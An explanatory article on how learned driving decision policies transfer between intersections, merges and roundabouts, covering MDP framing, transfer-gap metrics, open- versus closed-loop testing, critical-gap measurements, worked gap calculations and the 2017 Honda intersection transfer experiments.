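# How well learned driving decision systems transfer between intersections, merges and roundabouts, and what simulator tests show about safety

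## Driving decision systems and the ways transfer is tested

A driving decision system is the part of an automated vehicle's software that chooses what the vehicle does next, such as whether to enter a junction or wait, how fast to approach it, and when to change lanes. Engineers can write such a system as a set of rules, but over the past decade many research groups have trained one instead, usually in a traffic simulator and often on a single kind of road, such as an intersection without traffic lights. The vehicle whose decisions are being studied is called the ego vehicle. Its policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to an action.

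A policy that crosses a simulated intersection well may not cope with a motorway merge or a roundabout, where paths meet differently and other vehicles have priority. How well it transfers depends partly on what the policy outputs and how its designers trained it, and what researchers can conclude about transfer depends on how they test it.

### Where the decision layer sits

Most descriptions of an automated vehicle divide its software into perception, planning and control. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Sensors and recognition algorithms build a picture of the surroundings, the planning module makes a decision and turns it into a trajectory, and the control module turns the trajectory into steering and pedal commands. Decision-making is part of planning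 in this sequence, but learned policies often produce control commands directly. Of the 64 studies classified in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021), 34 used a learned model to produce control commands, and 18 used one to choose behaviours for conventional software to carry out. In the other 12, the model planned trajectories or worked at several levels at once.

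The most limited decision systems choose only between waiting and going. In *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections* (Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura, 2017), the ego vehicle had a known path through the junction, so the policy only chose when to start. After that, a standard car-following rule kept the distance to the vehicle in front.

A policy can also output a reference speed. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposes a speed ten times a second and passes it to a model predictive controller (MPC). An MPC repeatedly solves a short-horizon optimisation over a model of the vehicle's motion, applying only the first acceleration and steering command each time. Other policies output a manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane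 or moving left, and leave the path to a planner. Others output steering and throttle directly. Designers train end-to-end systems as a single piece, from sensor data to driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that trajectories have become the most common output of these systems, partly because a controller can track them and other software can check them for collisions.

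A policy's output determines how much of the driving has to transfer. A policy that only decides whether to wait or go doesn't steer, so on a new road it fails mainly through bad timing. A policy that steers encodes the shape of its training roads and its judgement of gaps together in its weights, so either could be the cause when it fails on a new road.

### An intersection as a Markov decision process

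Researchers usually describe this kind of task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward (a number received at each step). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

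Isele and colleagues represent the state as a grid of 18 by 26 cells and assume that every car is visible. The five actions are to go, or to wait for one, two, four or eight time steps of 0.2 seconds. The transitions come from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves the other cars. The reward is +1 for getting through the intersection, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. A trial lasts at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds.

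Those numbers determine how much collision risk a policy will accept to save time. Suppose the vehicle can go now with a 10% chance of a collision, or wait six seconds (30 steps) for a gap that is certainly safe. Leaving out the discount and the time of the crossing itself, going now is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and waiting is worth 1 − 30 × 0.01 = 0.7, so a policy that maximises this reward goes. Each second saved offsets 2.5 percentage points of collision probability, and discounting favours going now even more. Few drivers would accept that trade-off, which comes from the reward the designers wrote, and every policy's collision rate reflects some such choice.

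Real driving fits an MDP imperfectly because a vehicle cannot observe other drivers' intentions. The standard extension is the partially observable MDP, in which the policy receives an observation instead of the full state.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstration

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in the simulator, and the training algorithm shifts it towards actions that led to more reward in total. Two RL methods account for most of the transfer experiments. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards what has just happened:

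Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The trained policy takes the action with the highest value, which suits a small set of actions such as wait and go. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates these values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself and doesn't need a fixed list of actions, so it can produce a speed or a steering angle. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the policy, since a single bad update could otherwise undo much of the training.

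Imitation learning replaces the reward with recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation by minimising the squared difference between its action and the expert's. Human driving logs are plentiful, and nobody has to design a reward. But the logs cover only situations the expert got into. A small error takes the vehicle slightly off the expert's path, where the network has fewer examples and errs more, so the errors compound. Zhu and Zhao describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the trained policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, and the expert's answers are added to the training data. RL suffers less from this problem because the policy trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, though only on the roads in its simulator.

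### Four experiments that authors call generalisation

Zero-shot transfer tests how a trained policy performs on an unfamiliar kind of road without further training. For example, researchers might freeze a policy trained at intersections and run it on merges. A good score is easy to interpret, but a bad score is ambiguous because the policy may have misjudged the gaps, or the merge may have produced input values that were absent from its training.

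With fine-tuning, the group continues training the policy on merges. To tell whether the earlier intersection training helped, the group has to compare the policy with a network that starts from random weights and gets the same merge training, since enough of that training would produce a good merge policy by itself. Isele and colleagues look for a "jumpstart" (a higher score than that network's at the outset) and better asymptotic performance (a higher score at the end). The group also has to retest the policy at intersections, because neural networks tend to lose an earlier skill while they learn a later one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

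Joint training puts intersections and merges in the same training set. Good performance on both shows that one network can learn both tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to install a single policy in a car. But it doesn't show how well that network would handle a roundabout or any other situation absent from the training set.

Per-scenario retraining uses the same method to train a new policy for each interaction type. It tests the method (the inputs, the reward and the algorithm), but each policy is evaluated only on the scenario it was trained on. Rahmani and colleagues raise this point against an earlier combination of RL and MPC by Brito and colleagues, who trained and evaluated separate policies for each scenario. In favour of separate policies, Tian and colleagues argue that highways, merges, roundabouts and unsignalised intersections place such different demands on a vehicle that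 they need tailored algorithms, and a car with a map could in principle switch policies from one road to the next. Good scores from several retrained policies are evidence for that kind of system, but not that any one policy generalises.

### The transfer gap

Write S(A→B) for the score on task B of a policy trained on task A. Then:

transfer gap = S(B→B) − S(A→B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained on intersections succeeds in 90% of intersection trials and 70% of merge trials, while a policy trained on merges succeeds in 95% of merge trials. The transfer gap is the difference between their success rates on merges, 95 − 70 = 25 percentage points. If the merge-trained policy instead succeeded in only 72% of merge trials, the gap would be 2 points. The intersection policy would then be nearly as good at merging as the policy trained for it, though the merges would be hard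 for both. The intersection policy's scores are the same in both cases, so an experiment must also test a merge-trained policy to measure the transfer gap.

The fall from 90 to 70 is a different quantity, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the generalisation gap in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is the training score minus the test score of the same policy, S(A→A) − S(A→B), and is 20 points in both versions. They warn that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when training and test rewards are not comparable.

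The transfer gap avoids the first of these problems, since a random policy would fall far behind a competent specialist, but it depends on how the specialist was trained. A badly trained specialist makes the gap look small, and if the specialist had different inputs or a longer training run, the gap reflects those differences too. Chance can also produce a small gap. With 1,000 trials per policy and success rates around 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the true value of the 2-point gap above could easily be zero. Even a real small gap doesn't show that a policy is safe, because a vehicle that fails in 30% of merges is unusable however badly the specialist drives.

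### What changes between training and test

Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation is a class of problems rather than a single problem. They formalise it with the contextual MDP, an MDP with an added context that stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about that episode except the available actions. In driving, the context could include the location, the weather or the road surface. The experimenter trains a system on some contexts and tests it on others. The test contexts may come from the same distribution as the training contexts, as when a simulator generates new random traffic for the same junction, or from a different distribution.

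It helps to distinguish four changes when testing how decision policies transfer. A new layout of the same interaction type, such as an intersection with more lanes, changes distances and the number of traffic streams to cross. A new traffic density changes how often a usable gap appears. Rahmani and colleagues trained with ten vehicles present at the start of an episode and also tested with five and with two. A new interaction type changes where paths meet and who must give way. A new simulator can change how the ego vehicle responds to commands and how the simulated drivers behave, even on an identical map. A policy can handle one of these changes and fail under another, so if it fails in an experiment that makes two changes together, the cause is unclear.

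*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues for the driving simulator CARLA, matches each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, the benchmark has 100 such pairs. Road geometry, starting points, traffic and destination stay the same within a pair, but the altered route adds something like a crossing animal or a fully blocked road. The benchmark measures the percentage change in score between the two routes.

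Comparing one policy on the same road geometry with and without an addition isolates the cause of a performance drop far better than comparing averages over different roads. However, an addition that would make driving harder for any driver also counts as poor generalisation. Because the geometry stays fixed, the benchmark does not test transfer from one interaction type to another.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

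In a closed-loop test, the policy drives and its actions change what happens next. For example, a vehicle that hesitates at a merge faces a different gap a second later. In an open-loop test, the policy produces outputs for recorded situations, and the evaluator compares them with the recording, typically by the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own errors, because its outputs don't affect the situations it faces next.

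Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree sharply. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems. The rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36 (p = 0.43), where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but UniAD had the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a single model's plans lay closer to the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed episodes (2.0 metres).

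*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. It simulates a short plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths, then scores the outcome for collisions, progress and other properties instead of distance from the human driver's path. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop score. The rankings differed for SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight but came third on NAVSIM's overall score and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their closed-loop score therefore mixes safety and progress. It also comes from a simulator, so the correlation is between two simulated scores, neither of which was measured on a real road.

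Closed-loop tests also differ in whether the traffic is reactive, meaning that the simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle. If they follow fixed paths, a car on the main road will hit a merging vehicle that a human driver would have let in.

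## How intersections, merges and roundabouts differ as decision problems

Motorway drivers will often slow down or change lanes for a vehicle joining from a ramp, but drivers on a main road don't expect to brake for a car pulling out of a side street. Differences like this determine what a driving policy has to learn on each kind of road. Traffic engineers had measured many of them long before anyone trained a policy.

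This section uses one example of each interaction type: a car crossing a main road from a side road at a junction without traffic lights, a car joining a motorway from an on-ramp, and a car entering a single-lane roundabout. The examples assume that traffic drives on the right and goes anticlockwise round roundabouts, because most of the measurements come from the United States.

### Conflict points

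Engineers describe a junction's geometry by its conflict points. *Roundabouts*, a design guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines a conflict point as a place where the paths of two road users cross, merge or diverge, or where one queues behind another. FHWA counts 32 such points between vehicles at a four-leg intersection: 16 crossing, 8 merging and 8 diverging. The equivalent single-lane roundabout has 4 merging points, 4 diverging points and no crossing points.

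An on-ramp that joins one motorway lane has a single merging point, although the driver can choose where along the acceleration lane to move across. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Conflict Points* lists 8 merging points, 8 diverging points and no crossing points for a whole cloverleaf interchange.

Crossing conflicts are the most likely to injure or kill, according to FHWA's guide, and typically produce right-angle and head-on crashes. Merging conflicts mostly produce sideswipes and rear-end crashes. Relative speed explains much of the difference in severity. A car that crosses at a right angle at 8 m/s (29 km/h) in front of traffic doing 15 m/s (54 km/h) has a speed relative to that traffic of √(8² + 15²) = 17 m/s. When vehicles travel in the same direction, their relative speed is the difference between their speeds, so a car that leaves a ramp at 20 m/s among traffic at 30 m/s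 has a relative speed of 10 m/s, which falls to zero as the car accelerates to match the traffic.

Conflict point counts alone aren't enough to rank the three road layouts by difficulty. The guide tells engineers to weigh each conflict point by the traffic on the two paths and the relative speed of that traffic. TxDOT adds that a layout with more conflict points can work as well as one with fewer if its points are further apart.

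### Who gives way and what waiting costs

At a two-way stop, drivers on the side road yield to traffic on the main road. At an all-way stop, everyone stops and drivers go roughly in order of arrival, but they may disagree about who goes first when two arrive together. Vehicles entering a roundabout yield to those already in it. Ramp traffic normally yields to motorway traffic, though at a "zipper" merge, where two lanes become one, vehicles take turns.

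Drivers don't always follow these rules. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who entered a busy roundabout out of turn and forced a circulating car to stop. Such behaviour is common enough on congested motorways that *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) treats forced merges as a separate category, alongside normal and cooperative ones. In a cooperative merge the driver behind makes room, while in a forced merge the joining driver moves in and the driver behind has to react. A policy therefore has to predict what other drivers will do as well as apply the rules.

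Intersections, merges and roundabouts also differ in how waiting affects a vehicle. At a stop line, waiting mostly just delays the vehicle, because the next gap presents the same problem as the last one. The yield line of a roundabout is similar, except that a driver who arrives during a gap needn't stop. On a ramp, a vehicle can't wait indefinitely because the lane ends, and Lin and Tian (2025) note in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that the ramp's length leaves only a short decision horizon. Slowing down to wait also increases the speed difference from the motorway traffic, so the vehicle then needs a larger gap than the one it rejected.

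The table compares intersections, merges and roundabouts. The last column shows which part of the decision process each difference changes. In that column, "dynamics" means the transition function, including how other drivers respond.

| | Crossing a main road | Joining a motorway | Entering a single-lane roundabout | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict geometry | 32 points on the whole junction, 16 of them crossing | One merging point per ramp | 8 points on the whole roundabout, none crossing | Dynamics: which movements end in a collision |
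| Right of way | Main road, or order of arrival at an all-way stop | Motorway traffic, though drivers may make room | Circulating traffic | Dynamics: who is likely to brake |
| Relative speed | 15 to 17 m/s, at right angles | 10 m/s, falling to zero | 8 m/s, falling to zero | Observations: range of speeds. Reward: severity of a crash |
| Waiting | Possible at the line | Only until the lane ends, and it makes the merge harder | Possible at the line | Dynamics and horizon |
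| Direction of threats | Left, right and opposite | Behind on one side, plus the vehicle ahead | Mainly left | Observations |
| Length of interaction | About 4 s | About 5 s, before a fixed end point | About 4 s to enter, then several more to the exit | Horizon |

The speeds and times are those of the worked example further on, and real junctions vary around them.

### Critical gaps that engineers have measured

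At intersections, merges and roundabouts, the driver has to judge whether a gap in the traffic is long enough. The critical gap is the shortest gap a driver will accept. FHWA's *Accelerating Roundabout Implementation in the United States* (2015) uses the related term critical headway, the minimum headway in the main stream that lets one vehicle enter.

Nobody can observe a critical gap directly. A driver who rejects a three-second gap and then accepts a six-second one has a critical gap between the two. Engineers collect many such pairs, assume that critical gaps follow a particular distribution (log-normal in FHWA's study), and find the mean and spread that make the observed choices most probable.

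*Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time*, a chapter of a US study from the 1990s, recommends a critical gap at two-way stops of 6.2 seconds for a right turn out of the side road, 6.5 for going straight across and 7.1 for a left turn. A left turn off the main road needs only 4.1 seconds. Bentley's *CUBE CONNECT Edition Help*, a manual for traffic-modelling software, lists the same four figures as defaults for a two-lane main road. For a four-lane main road, its defaults rise to 6.9 seconds for the right turn and 7.5 for the left turn out of the side road.

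*Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) found shorter gaps, 5.3 seconds for right turns and 6.2 seconds for left turns, using recordings from volunteers' own cars on 466 trips through 60 T-intersections. Road designers allow more time than either study found. TxDOT's *Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road* sets 7.5 seconds for a passenger car turning left from a stop, and engineers use this figure to decide how far along the main road a driver must be able to see.

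At single-lane roundabouts, FHWA's researchers analysed 2,742 observations and found an average of 4.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Averages for individual entries ranged from 3.3 to 6.5 seconds. Much of that spread was regional, with entries in Carmel, Indiana, averaging 3.3 to 4.5 seconds and entries in New York State 4.6 to 5.5. Carmel has one of the largest concentrations of roundabouts in the country, so its drivers' familiarity with them is a plausible reason for the difference. The regional difference is about as large as the difference between entering a roundabout and turning right from a stop. A policy trained with simulated drivers who behave like those in one town could therefore encounter substantially different behaviour at another town's roundabouts.

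The evidence for merges is more limited. The right-turn regression in *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time* includes two sites where the side road meets the main road at a small angle, which makes the turn similar to a motorway on-ramp. The small angle reduced the critical gap by 2.43 seconds. Subtracting that from the regression's baseline of 6.27 seconds leaves about 3.8 seconds. Two sites can't establish a general value, and according to the chapter, unusual sites may have biased its equations. A shorter gap makes sense, though, because a driver who is already moving needs less time to match the speed of traffic. A single value is even less useful in congestion, where the gap a driver accepts depends on whether someone is making room.

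A critical gap describes what drivers do, not a safety limit. *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time* found that it shrinks as delay grows, and Li and colleagues found that drivers who had waited more than nine seconds tended to be more willing to accept a given gap. A policy trained to imitate human gap choices will also copy this tendency to accept smaller gaps after a longer wait.

### One gap calculation for three roads

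We can calculate the physical minimum for these choices by assuming that the ego vehicle accelerates at a constant 2 m/s² on all three roads and that nobody else changes speed. This is brisk driving, since left-turning cars in the recordings that Li and colleagues analysed peaked at about 2.0 m/s² and averaged 1.25 m/s².

**Crossing.** From rest, the vehicle has to travel 17 metres before its rear bumper is clear of the other lanes. The time follows from d = ½at²:

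t = √(2 × 17 / 2) = 4.1 seconds

A car approaching at 15 m/s covers 62 metres in that time, so it must be at least 62 metres away when the ego vehicle sets off.

A merging vehicle that takes 5 seconds to accelerate steadily from 20 to 30 m/s averages 25 m/s and uses 125 metres of lane. A motorway car behind it at a steady 30 m/s covers 150 metres in the same time, so the distance between them shrinks by 25 metres. Because the merging vehicle ends up directly in front of that car, there must also be a following distance between them. One second at 30 m/s adds 30 metres, so the motorway car must start at least 55 metres, or 1.8 seconds, behind.

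The vehicle entering the roundabout accelerates from rest to 8 m/s in 4 seconds, over 16 metres. A circulating car at 8 m/s covers 32 metres in that time, so it gains 16 metres on the entering vehicle. Keeping one second of headway adds 8 metres, so the circulating car must start at least 24 metres back, which is 3.0 seconds away at its speed.

The merge and the roundabout entry follow the same formula. If the follower drives at speed v and the ego vehicle starts at speed u, the required distance is

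(v − u)² / 2a + v × 1 second

The crossing needs a different formula, because the ego vehicle leaves the other car's lane and never has to match its speed.

Suppose a policy has learned at the intersection to go whenever the nearest conflicting car is at least 62 metres away. A typical single-lane roundabout is 30 to 35 metres across, with an outer circumference of roughly 95 to 110 metres, so the policy would wait until more than half the circle was empty. At 8 m/s, 62 metres is a gap of 7.7 seconds, compared with the 4.7 seconds that human drivers accept on average. The vehicle would be safe but might rarely enter the roundabout in steady traffic.

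The opposite error is dangerous. If a policy learned to accept a 24-metre gap at the roundabout and applied the same rule at the intersection, the approaching car would arrive after 1.6 seconds, when the ego vehicle had moved only 2.6 metres and its front was starting to block the road. On the motorway, the following car would close the whole gap before the two cars' speeds matched. In both cases, avoiding a collision would depend on the other driver braking.

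The intersection requires a gap of 62 metres, more than the 55 metres required for a merge from a starting speed of 20 m/s. From 15 m/s, the merge requires 86 metres. If the vehicle stops at the end of the ramp, it needs a gap of 255 metres, or 8.5 seconds, and 225 metres of road to reach motorway speed. Waiting at a stop line does not cause a comparable increase in the gap required at the intersection.

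A threshold in seconds transfers somewhat better than one in metres, since the three minimums are 4.1, 1.8 and 3.0 seconds. A policy that always required 4.1 seconds would be safe on all three roads at these starting speeds, but it would reject every motorway gap between 1.8 and 4.1 seconds while the car approached the end of its lane.

The calculation leaves out reaction time, the room a merging vehicle needs in front of it, and the chance that the other driver slows down. Human drivers' critical gap is 6.5 seconds for going straight across and 4.7 seconds for entering a roundabout, which is 2.4 and 1.7 seconds longer than the calculated minimums. At the average acceleration of 1.25 m/s² that Li and colleagues measured for left turns, the crossing would take 5.2 seconds and need 78 metres.

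Given the distance, the other vehicle's speed and its own speed, a neural network policy could learn a rule that works on all three types of road, but the difficulty lies in the training data. If every car on the simulated main road drives at 15 m/s, "go at 62 metres" and "go at 4.1 seconds" are the same rule and earn the same reward, so training can't favour the version that would transfer better to a roundabout. Varying the traffic speed would distinguish the two rules, even if the policy trained only at the intersection.

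### What changes for the policy

The observations change because the relevant vehicles come from different places at different speeds. At an intersection, the policy needs information about traffic from the left, the right and the road opposite. A merging policy depends mainly on traffic behind the vehicle, in an area that may have been irrelevant to a crossing. A network that learned to cross in front of traffic at 15 m/s has also never received an input of 30 m/s. Even within one manoeuvre, traffic from different directions can require different judgements. For left turns at T-intersections, *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time* reports that drivers rejected longer gaps in traffic from the right than in traffic from the left. The turning driver only crosses the path of cars from the left, but has to get up to speed in front of cars from the right.

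The dynamics change because the same action has different consequences. A vehicle that waits at a stop line stays where it is, but one that waits on a ramp either uses up the remaining lane or loses speed. If a vehicle goes early, a motorway driver may move over, while a driver with priority at an intersection may react too late to brake. A policy trained among simulated drivers who always make room would learn to rely on them doing so.

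The reward has to change too. In the intersection experiment by Isele and colleagues, every collision subtracted 1 point, regardless of impact speed. The experiment needed no penalty for reaching the end of a lane, because that failure can't happen at an intersection. For a merge, the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize stopping on the ramp compared with forcing a way in. On a roundabout, the policy also needs the intended exit as an input, and a reward for just getting through would count leaving at the wrong exit as a success. In Tian and colleagues' example of a two-lane roundabout with three exits, a vehicle can stay in the outer lane to reach the nearest exit, but to reach the furthest it has to find a moment to move into the inner lane and then change back before the exit.

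The horizon is the length of future time that a decision has to take into account. Crossing an intersection takes about four seconds once the vehicle commits. On an acceleration lane 200 metres long, a vehicle that needs 125 metres to reach motorway speed can delay its decision for 75 metres, or less than four seconds at 20 m/s. A left turn around a small single-lane roundabout takes about ten seconds from the yield line to the exit. If a policy acts every 0.2 seconds with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty four seconds ahead keeps 82% of its weight and one ten seconds ahead keeps 61%, so the same settings give less weight to a mistake late in the roundabout.

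The number of vehicles also affects how hard the decision is. In *Integrating Occupancy Grids with Spatial-Temporal Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Vehicle Control*, Redmill, Zhang and Yurtsever (2025) simulated a four-arm, two-lane roundabout. As more vehicles approached the entry, a planner that searched through possible sequences of manoeuvres needed more time, and producing a successful plan within a fixed budget became harder. Uncertainty in the action choices of two learned policies also increased when the number of incoming vehicles rose from at most two to three and then four.

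### Whether a roundabout is a series of merges

Intersections, merges and roundabouts share part of the decision problem. In each, the policy has to estimate when another vehicle will reach the place where the two paths meet, compare that with the time its own vehicle needs, and predict whether the other driver will yield. If a policy has learned to make these estimates in a general form, they could be useful in all three.

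Merges and roundabouts appear to have more in common. A single-lane roundabout has no crossing points, and FHWA's guide explains that it converts every movement into right turns. Redmill and colleagues describe driving through one as continuous merging, yielding and exiting. On this view, a roundabout is a series of slow merges, and a policy trained on ramp merges should need little more than a speed adjustment.

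The geometry partly supports this. On a four-leg, single-lane roundabout, a car turning right passes one merging point, a car going straight passes two, and a car turning left passes three. But the car has to give way only at the first, where it enters. At later ones it has priority, and vehicles waiting at the next entry have to judge the gap in front of it. A policy trained to drive the ramp vehicle has been trained only to join traffic, but after entering the roundabout it would be in the position of the motorway car.

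Entering a roundabout is in some ways closer to turning right from a stop than to merging onto a motorway. The vehicle often starts from rest, can wait at the line for as long as it needs to, and joins traffic moving at 8 m/s instead of 30 m/s. FHWA's guide makes the same comparison, describing roundabouts as having "the simplicity of a 'T' intersection". A car turning right from rest into traffic moving at 15 m/s also has to accelerate in front of a follower. By the formula used for the roundabout, with only the speeds changed, it needs 71 metres.

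Exiting traffic is another reason to compare entering a roundabout with turning right at an intersection rather than with merging onto a motorway. NCHRP, the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, notes that a driver waiting to enter a roundabout may be unsure whether an approaching car will exit first. A driver at a two-way stop has the same doubt about a main-road car that might turn right into the side road. A motorway car can change lanes, but it rarely turns off just before an on-ramp joins. Including exiting vehicles didn't significantly improve NCHRP's models of roundabout capacity, so their effect on average traffic flow may be small. That result is weak evidence about safety, because a capacity model predicts how many vehicles enter and doesn't count how many drivers misjudge the entry. According to FHWA's guide, most reported crashes at roundabouts happen because a driver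 fails to yield on entry.

In a two-lane roundabout, drivers can also choose the wrong lane or turn from the wrong one, and the guide lists both as conflicts that single-lane roundabouts don't have. A policy would need to plan lane changes around its exit as well as find a gap.

Treating a single-lane roundabout as a series of merges therefore describes fairly well where paths meet, but it is a poor guide to which training will transfer. The manoeuvre a policy practised may matter more than the type of road it practised on. Eight of the 32 conflict points at a four-leg intersection are merging points, and a policy that learned to turn right there has stopped at a line, watched traffic from the left and accelerated into a gap. A policy that only drove straight across has never had to match another vehicle's speed, even though it also trained on intersections.

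## Transfer between kinds of intersection: the 2017 Honda experiments

Turning right, turning left and going straight at the same intersection are different decision problems, because each involves different traffic and different gaps. In 2017 Isele and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Honda Research Institute, tested how well a policy trained on one of these tasks handles the others. They trained a separate network on each of five tasks and ran every network on all five, so they could compare each network's performance on a new task with that of the network trained on that task.

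### Five tasks and one small network

The network decides only when to set off, based on an overhead grid of 18 by 26 cells. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that each occupied cell holds a marker showing it is occupied, along with the heading and speed of the car there. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole grid, and a layer of 100 units turn this input into one value for going and one for each of the four waits. During training, the vehicle acts at random 5% of the time to explore.

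Three of the tasks involve single-lane roads: turning right, turning left and going straight across. The other two are a left turn across two lanes and a crossing of six lanes. The SUMO simulator releases a car into each lane with a probability of 0.2 per second. The speed limit is 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle starts from rest. The simulated drivers can brake for it.

Isele and colleagues trained each network for 25,000 iterations and then copied it unchanged to the other tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with the matched results in bold.

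| Tested on | Trained on right turn | Trained on left turn | Trained on two-lane left turn | Trained on straight crossing | Trained on six-lane crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | **99.0** | 98.5 | 81.1 | 98.1 | 74.1 |
| Left turn | 87.7 | **96.3** | 76.8 | 95.1 | 66.2 |
| Two-lane left turn | 70.1 | 76.3 | **91.7** | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Straight crossing | 87.2 | 97.2 | 79.0 | **97.6** | 69.9 |
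| Six-lane crossing | 58.7 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 62.4 | **78.5** |

Networks succeeded in an average of 92.6% of trials on the kind of intersection they were trained on and 78.0% on other kinds, a mean transfer gap of 14.6 percentage points. Individual gaps range from 0.4 to 30.1 points, and no transferred network beat the one trained for that kind of intersection. Almost every failure was a collision, which happened because the network went at the wrong moment. Time-outs, in which it waited too long, account for at most about 0.2% of trials in any cell of the table.

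The single-lane tasks transfer well to one another, averaging 94.0% compared with 97.6% for the specialists. Most of that loss comes from the network trained on right turns, which reached only about 87% on left turns and straight crossings. A right turn joins the near lane, so a policy can learn it while ignoring a lane that matters in every other task. The left-turn network, which had to account for traffic from both directions, scored 98.5% on right turns.

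Training on the hardest task did not prepare a network for the easier ones. The six-lane network succeeded in 74.1% of right turns, compared with 99.0% for the specialist. Its successful right turns took 4.02 seconds on average, compared with the specialist's 4.70, and it was also faster than the specialist on each of the other three easier tasks. One possible reason is that six lanes are rarely clear at the same time, so a policy that has to cross them earns more reward by accepting some risk. On a quieter road, the same policy would set off even when a safe gap was about to open.

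Isele and colleagues also describe the two multi-lane tasks as related, but their results support this for transfer in only one direction. The network trained on two-lane left turns did best of the transferred networks at the six-lane crossing. The network trained on the six-lane crossing scored 74.6% on two-lane left turns, slightly behind the network trained on single-lane left turns.

### How much depends on the training

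These specialists were far from fully trained. In the companion paper, Isele and colleagues trained each network on 250,000 simulations and raised the collision penalty from 1 point to 10. Success rose to 98.5% on the six-lane crossing and to at least 99.8% on the other four tasks. They kept training short for the transfer test to prevent overfitting, and they report no transfer results for the longer-trained networks. Longer training might have widened the performance differences by fitting each network more closely to its own task, or narrowed them by teaching the networks to judge gaps in traffic better.

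The two papers print the same transfer table but describe different conditions, so at least one description can't apply to it. The companion paper gives a collision penalty of 10 and a traffic probability of 0.7 at the six-lane crossing, while the transfer paper gives a penalty of 1 and a probability of 0.2 everywhere. The penalty affects the explanation based on risk, because saving a second offsets 2.5 percentage points of collision probability when the penalty is 1, but less than half a point when it is 10.

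The companion paper also compares its networks with a rule based on time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present motion. The ego vehicle goes only when this time exceeds a threshold. For each task, the experimenters chose the lowest threshold that produced no collisions. The rule succeeded in over 99% of trials on four tasks but in only 39.2% at the six-lane crossing, where it usually ran out of time and a random policy succeeded in 29.9%. The learned networks reached the far side 28% faster than the rule on average but had a few collisions. The rule did not have to transfer between tasks either, since its threshold was set separately for each one.

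### Fine-tuning and forgetting

To test fine-tuning, Isele and colleagues trained a network for 10,000 iterations on one task and then for 25,000 on another. They compared it with a network that started the second task from random weights. The pre-trained network performed better at the start of the second task in every pair they tested, and in several pairs it also performed better at the end. Its better final performance may be partly due to having trained for more iterations in total.

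They then tested the fine-tuned networks on the first task again. Success had fallen, but it was still higher than for a network trained only on the second task. This difference was largest when the two tasks were least similar. Isele and colleagues suggest that such tasks have few grid states in common, so a network trained on the second keeps much of what it learned from the first.

In another experiment, Isele and colleagues trained a single network on all five tasks in turn, beginning with straight crossings. Performance on every task improved at first, but after about 5,000 trials success on right turns began to fall. When the network reached the six-lane crossing, it improved at two-lane left turns but got worse at all three single-lane tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers deliberately used a task order that produced forgetting, so the experiment shows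 that it can happen but not how common it is.

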